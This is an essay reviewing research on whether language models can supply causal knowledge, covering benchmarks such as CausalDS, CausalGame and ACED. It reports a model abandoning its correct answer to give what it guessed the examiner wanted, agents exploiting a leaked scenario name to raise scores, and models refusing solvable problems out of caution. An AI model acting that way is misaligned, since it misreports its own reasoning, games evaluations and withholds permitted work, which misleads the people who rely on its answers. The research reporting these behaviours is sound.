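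Experts probably help most with choosing the question, including what to count. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares two forecasts of where more than seven people would die along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted 19 map squares and a model that matches patterns in past violence predicted eight, while seven squares actually passed that threshold. The second model was closer on the number of squares, but that doesn't show that it chose the right ones. An aid agency deciding where to send food might care more about which roads are safe.

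Fentanyl analysts gave the builders of SABLE SPEAR similar help by saying which datasets were worth searching. The general needs such help too. A forecaster could use the one year of records to rank the districts by risk without asking about the patrols. Someone who knew the country might point out that there was no election that year but there will be one next spring. The general would then want to know what withdrawing the patrols would do during an election, which the records from the hundred districts can't show.

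## Can language models supply the missing domain knowledge?

The general could also have learned about the election from a language model. The date isn't in the records of the hundred districts, but it is in newspapers, and language models are trained on text of that kind. They are also trained on reports of randomised trials, army manuals, disputes between historians, and memoirs in which commanders explain why they attacked. Much of the debate between proponents of the four positions assumed that "data" meant a table of observations. The proponents also disagree about whether a system trained on text about experiments, theories and reasons has the knowledge that a table lacks, or can only repeat that text.

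### Variable names and causal parrots

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published the best-known early results in 2023. In one test, the task was to identify which variable affects the other in about a hundred pairs of real variables, such as a weather station's altitude and its temperature. Earlier algorithms had used the variables' measured values, for instance by analyzing the shape of the noise. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the variables' names, and it got 97% of the pairs right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

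Nobody needs data to know that warming a weather station won't lower its altitude. Analysts need this kind of knowledge to draw a causal graph, and Kıcıman and colleagues suggested that language models could take over some of the work that experts do. They also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the dataset used to test it.

Matej Zečević and colleagues took a harsher view the same year, calling language models "causal parrots". Many sentences state causal facts, such as that air gets colder with altitude. A model that learns which words tend to go together will learn to repeat those facts. It can then answer a question about an intervention by repeating the recorded result of someone else's experiment, without inferring anything about causes.

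Both accounts fit the 97% figure, but they predict different results for a case that nobody has written about. If a model only repeats the literature on insurgencies, the general could still learn from it that patrols sometimes turn people hostile, but not whether the patrols or the hostility came first in these hundred districts, because no text records that.

### Checks for memorised answers

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested how much GPT-4 had memorised. They gave it the names and variables of well-known test graphs and asked for the arrows. It reproduced every arrow in three small graphs that researchers have used for decades. Someone who knew the subject might have guessed most of those. But GPT-4 also listed every variable in a much larger graph, Alarm, from the name alone, which it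 could not have done by reasoning about alarms.

They then tried four graphs that experts had drawn up after the model's training data ended. Given the graphs' names and variables, GPT-4 reproduced none of the arrows. That result must somewhat understate the model's knowledge, because on one of the four, an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease, a method that questions a language model step by step scored 0.54, where 1 means that every arrow is right and none is missing. The same method scored 0.93 on an old graph of similar size.

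Giving the PC algorithm the language model's graph as a starting point raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67, better than either the model or the algorithm did alone, so the text and the data each supplied information the other lacked. The expert graph used as the answer key is also imperfect, since it includes any arrow that at least two of the five experts agreed on.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of an analyst's job, using 744 published studies of real policies. A model is given a description of the policy and its setting, proposes how to estimate the effect, and is scored on how closely its proposal matches what the researchers did. GPT-5.1 had the best score among models without extra scaffolding, with 0.746 out of 1 on the older studies but only 0.578 on 74 studies from 2025. Shi and colleagues think many of the older studies were probably in its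 training data.

The details mostly support them. The score for listing the study's control variables fell from 0.94 on the older studies to 0.65 on the newer ones, and such a list is easier to remember than to deduce. The score for choosing the right method fell only from 0.53 to 0.49, but the right method was easier to guess in the newer studies. Of those 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without the policy. Always giving that answer would have been right for 57% of the newer studies and 36% of the older ones. GPT-5.1 scored well above that on the older studies and below it on the newer ones.

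The marking is strict, because a model gets no credit for a sound method that the researchers did not use. GPT-5.1 is also an old model by now, so its successors may score differently.

### Learning how to experiment

Text records methods as well as facts, so a model might learn from it how to discover things that nobody has written down. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is possible in principle. They trained a program to imitate records of an expert who experimented on a small system of variables and then used the findings to reach a goal. The program itself never experimented during training. Variable D never affected variable E in any of the training systems.

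In the test, the program had to make E as large as possible in systems where D was the strongest cause of E. It ran its own experiments, discovered D's effect and used it. The program can't have simply repeated its training records, because they didn't include this fact. In a further test, a language model learned an experimental strategy from a few worked examples in its prompt, and did better when the examples came with explanations.

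This is consistent with Pearl's rule that questions about interventions require information about interventions. The learner was passive, but unlike a program that only watched the system run undisturbed, it had data from someone else's interventions and could intervene itself during the test.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making nearly the best decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

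Suppose an officer should station an ambulance in a district only if the chance of an attack there is above 36%. The army then announces that it will patrol everywhere. If hostility came first, the chance of an attack is 30% and the ambulance should go elsewhere. If patrols came first, the chance is 42% and the ambulance should be stationed in the district. An officer who reliably makes the right choice must have some way of telling the two models apart.

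The proof relies on adjusting the changes until the decision flips. Suppose the officer starts sending the ambulance once insurgents also have orders to attack about 9% of districts, chosen at random, whatever else happens. Since 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.30 is about 0.36, we can work out that the officer had put the chance at 30%. With enough such tests, we could reconstruct the officer's whole causal graph.

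The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent has to know what has changed and cope with changes to every variable that matters to its payoff, and its decision must not affect those variables. This last condition holds in umbrella problems such as the ambulance, but not in the general's decision about patrols. The theorem shows that a sufficiently robust agent would need a causal model, not that any language model has one. We can only find out how robust today's models are by testing them.

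### Claiming too much and refusing too much

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) presents a test that is hard to pass by recall. A program draws a random structural causal model and generates a table of data from it, often with noisy measurements. A language model turns the causal graph into a story about a topic such as farming. The language model being tested reads the story, analyses the table with code it writes, and either answers a question or replies that the available information can't settle it. Leban and colleagues know the causal model behind each story, so they know which response is right.

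Twelve language models took an exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200, three times each. They almost always read the causal graph correctly from the story. On both exams, they also passed about 95% of the basic tasks with a recorded confounder, on average. They had difficulty with instrumental-variable and front-door problems.

In one story, a subsidy leads farmers to irrigate, and irrigation erodes the soil. How easily the soil drains affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it. The subsidy is an instrument, like the army's fuel lottery, so the graph alone isn't enough to determine irrigation's average effect on erosion. Seven of the twelve models answered on all three attempts that the graph was enough. One of them, Kimi K2.6, worked out the right answer but switched to the textbook one on the guess that the examiner wanted it, reasoning that "the problem might not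 be that nuanced".

The opposite error is to refuse when the effect can be calculated. It was common in front-door problems, where a model would notice the hidden common cause (the gene, in the smoking example) and give up, without using the step in between (the tar). These are results from the hard exam:

| Model | Instrument tasks, where refusing is right | Front-door tasks, where an answer exists |
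|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 86.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 37.9% | 4.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.6% | 40.8% |

GPT-5.5 does well in the first column, but its result in the second suggests that some of this was caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite tendency. A model's refusals are weak evidence about the problem unless the model does well on both kinds of task, and on this evidence OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came closest to doing so.

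The front-door average makes the models look worse than they were. When a model gives a number for an effect, the benchmark scores the number's accuracy separately and leaves the task out of the pass rate. If the model refuses, the task counts as a failure. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 yes-or-no tasks right and answers 15 of 20 numerical ones, refusing the other five. Its pass rate is 8 out of 15, or 53%, although it refused or gave a wrong yes-or-no answer on only seven of the 30 tasks.

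The models were also overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time. Most of the intervals that missed it were in about the right place but too narrow.

To check for recall, Leban and colleagues presented each of ten problems as four different stories, with the same data and the same right answer. Changing the story substantially changed Kimi K2.6's results on only one problem, and the weaker Qwen 3.6 35B's on three. But both models refused one front-door problem in the same two of its four versions, so the story still affected whether they found a solution.

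### Agents that run their own experiments

An analyst rarely gets a story that contains the whole graph. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model has to work out more for itself. It designs a drone by deciding how much to protect each of seven parts. It can test designs on 200 drones before submitting one for a fleet of 1,000, but it sees damage only on the drones that come back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. A designer who sees only the damage may be tempted to strengthen the antenna, which would make the drone easier to find.

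A well-known story from the Second World War points towards the right answer. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that damage on returning bombers shows where a plane can be hit and survive, so the armour should go elsewhere. Language models must have read many versions of that story, but the best of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got only 68.0% of its drones home. The best possible designs got between 78% and 85% home, and the unchanged design got 49%. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found a good setting for the antenna, then drifted back to a worse one.

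Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in their written reports. However, the graders were language models, and they agreed only moderately with one another when scoring causal reasoning. The scores may also be out of date. GPT-5.5 was among the stronger models in the drone game, but came eleventh of twelve overall on both *CausalDS* exams.

During development, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents knew more about the scenario than they should have. The software was leaking the scenario's name, which in one case included the words "deployment zone trap". In trials where an agent had picked up the name, survival was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers removed it. A high score caused by the leak would have looked the same as one earned by understanding the mechanism.

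*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) goes further and makes domain knowledge unreliable. Agents have to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse, using about 25 controls and 15 experiments. The names and units are realistic, but a program randomly chooses which controls matter, so an agent that trusts what it has read about greenhouses will often be wrong. To pass, an agent has to achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

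GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4%. But Gemini was among the best models in a companion test that specified which causal question to answer, so deciding what to test appears to be a separate skill. Even the best models almost never succeeded when the system had two independent faults, or when a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

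A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program relied on experiments to pick out the controls that worked, so its result doesn't show that correlation alone is enough. But it does suggest that the agents' broad training knowledge helped them little when they couldn't rely on the facts in it. Part of the agents' difficulty was that each turn showed them only their latest result and their own notes. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the time when it could see the whole conversation, up from 41% in the matching run without it.

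### Beliefs and aims

Text may help more with reasons than with causes. In novels, court reports and gossip, people often judge one another's aims using the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say such judgments require. A model trained on such text has much more information for inferring an armed group's aims than an algorithm given only a record of what the group did.

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room. The child has to predict that the owner will look in the old place. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as a six-year-old would. But Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In one story, a bag of popcorn was labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag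 transparent, the model still predicted that the person looking at it would believe the label.

SimpleToM, a 2024 test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, measured separately whether language models can infer what someone believes and whether they can use that to predict and judge the person's behaviour. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. An unsuspecting shopper would probably pay for them. GPT-4o recognised in about 95% of such stories that the person didn't know about the problem, but it predicted what the person would do next only about half the time and rarely judged that behaviour reasonable. Newer models may well have closed this gap.

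Even a perfect score would leave the intelligence analyst's main problem unsolved, because these stories include the facts needed to answer the question. If we tell a model that an Egyptian colonel has heard only about an exercise, it should easily infer that he expects an exercise. The analysts of October 1973 had no account of Sadat's plans that they trusted, and a model trained on the expert writing of that summer would probably have learned the experts' mistake about him.

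People's stated reasons may also be unreliable, since insurgents, for example, write for an audience. A language model can list the explanations a good analyst would consider, such as celebratory shooting at a wedding when soldiers report gunfire. Like the analyst, it needs evidence from the case to choose among them.

### Simulated respondents

If language models have learned how people tend to react, researchers could run an experiment on simulated people before trying it on real ones. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 how different kinds of people would respond to each version of a survey and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so memorized results can't explain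 it. The predicted effects tended to be larger than the real ones.

This is one of the best results for the view that knowledge of causes can come from text. The model predicted the effects of interventions in experiments that couldn't have been in its training data. But the interventions were mostly short messages, the outcomes were answers to questions, and the people were Americans, about whom a great deal has been written. A general who used a model to simulate a thousand villagers deciding whether to shelter insurgents would be relying on much less relevant text.

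George Gui and Olivier Toubia found a subtler problem, which is that a language model may respond to a price set by the researcher as if it were merely observed in the market. Suppose a researcher asks simulated customers whether they would buy a drink, and changes only the price in the prompt. The model may answer as if a high price meant that rival drinks were expensive too. In Pearl's notation, the researcher wanted P(buy | do(price)) and got something closer to P(buy | price). Stating in the prompt that the price is random, or specifying the rivals' prices, can reduce the problem if the researcher anticipates it.

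### Has the gap closed?

GPT-6 Astra can usually recognise a front-door problem and work out the effect, although nobody programmed rules about smoking and tar into it. An analyst without a statistician can now get help with a task that used to require years of training. One could conclude that the gap between patterns and causes has closed, because the model learned the theory from text.

One could also conclude from the same evidence that theory was needed all along. Pearl's rule and the causal hierarchy theorem concern what follows from observations of a system's variables. A medical journal also reports experiments and arguments about what their results mean, so a model that learns from it uses causal information that people collected.

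The second conclusion seems right about the logic, and the first is partly right about practice. Anyone with a language model can now get much of the knowledge that the earlier critics of pure data-mining wanted from experts. The knowledge still missing is mostly local, such as whether these villages were hostile before these soldiers arrived.

A model that learns theory from text also learns the text's mistakes. A model trained on the medical literature of 2001 would probably have repeated the mistaken claim that hormone therapy protects women's hearts. Experts made the same mistake, but an expert's causal graph shows which arrows it assumes, whereas a model may rely on an assumption that its answer doesn't state. It therefore helps to ask a model for the graph before asking for the answer. This order also fits the results in *CausalDS*, where models were much better at setting out the graph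 than at judging what followed from it.

### Telling understanding from recall

For some purposes the difference hardly matters. A doctor who wants to know whether two drugs interact needs only the right answer, which a model can supply from memory. The difference matters when the case is new, or when a familiar case has changed in a way that alters the answer.

New studies can help test whether a model relies on recall, but only until the next model is trained on them, and a new study may still resemble many old ones. Changing the story while keeping the problem the same shows whether a model depends on familiar wording. Changing the causal structure while keeping the wording almost the same is more revealing, because a model that relies on recall will still give the answer to the original problem.

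The hundred districts would make a small test of this kind. We could give a model the same table three times, each with a different background. In the first version, a survey found the hostility before any patrols set out, and the records include everything that influenced where the army patrolled. The model should answer that patrols cut attacks by 10 points. In the second, the army chose where to patrol at random, and people turned hostile afterwards. The correct answer is then that patrols raise attacks by 14 points. In the third, there is no information about dates or how the army chose, so the model should answer that the effect can't be determined from the table. We could then repeat the test with a fertiliser, a soil condition and a crop disease in place of the patrols, the hostility and the attacks, so that nothing the model has read about insurgencies would help.
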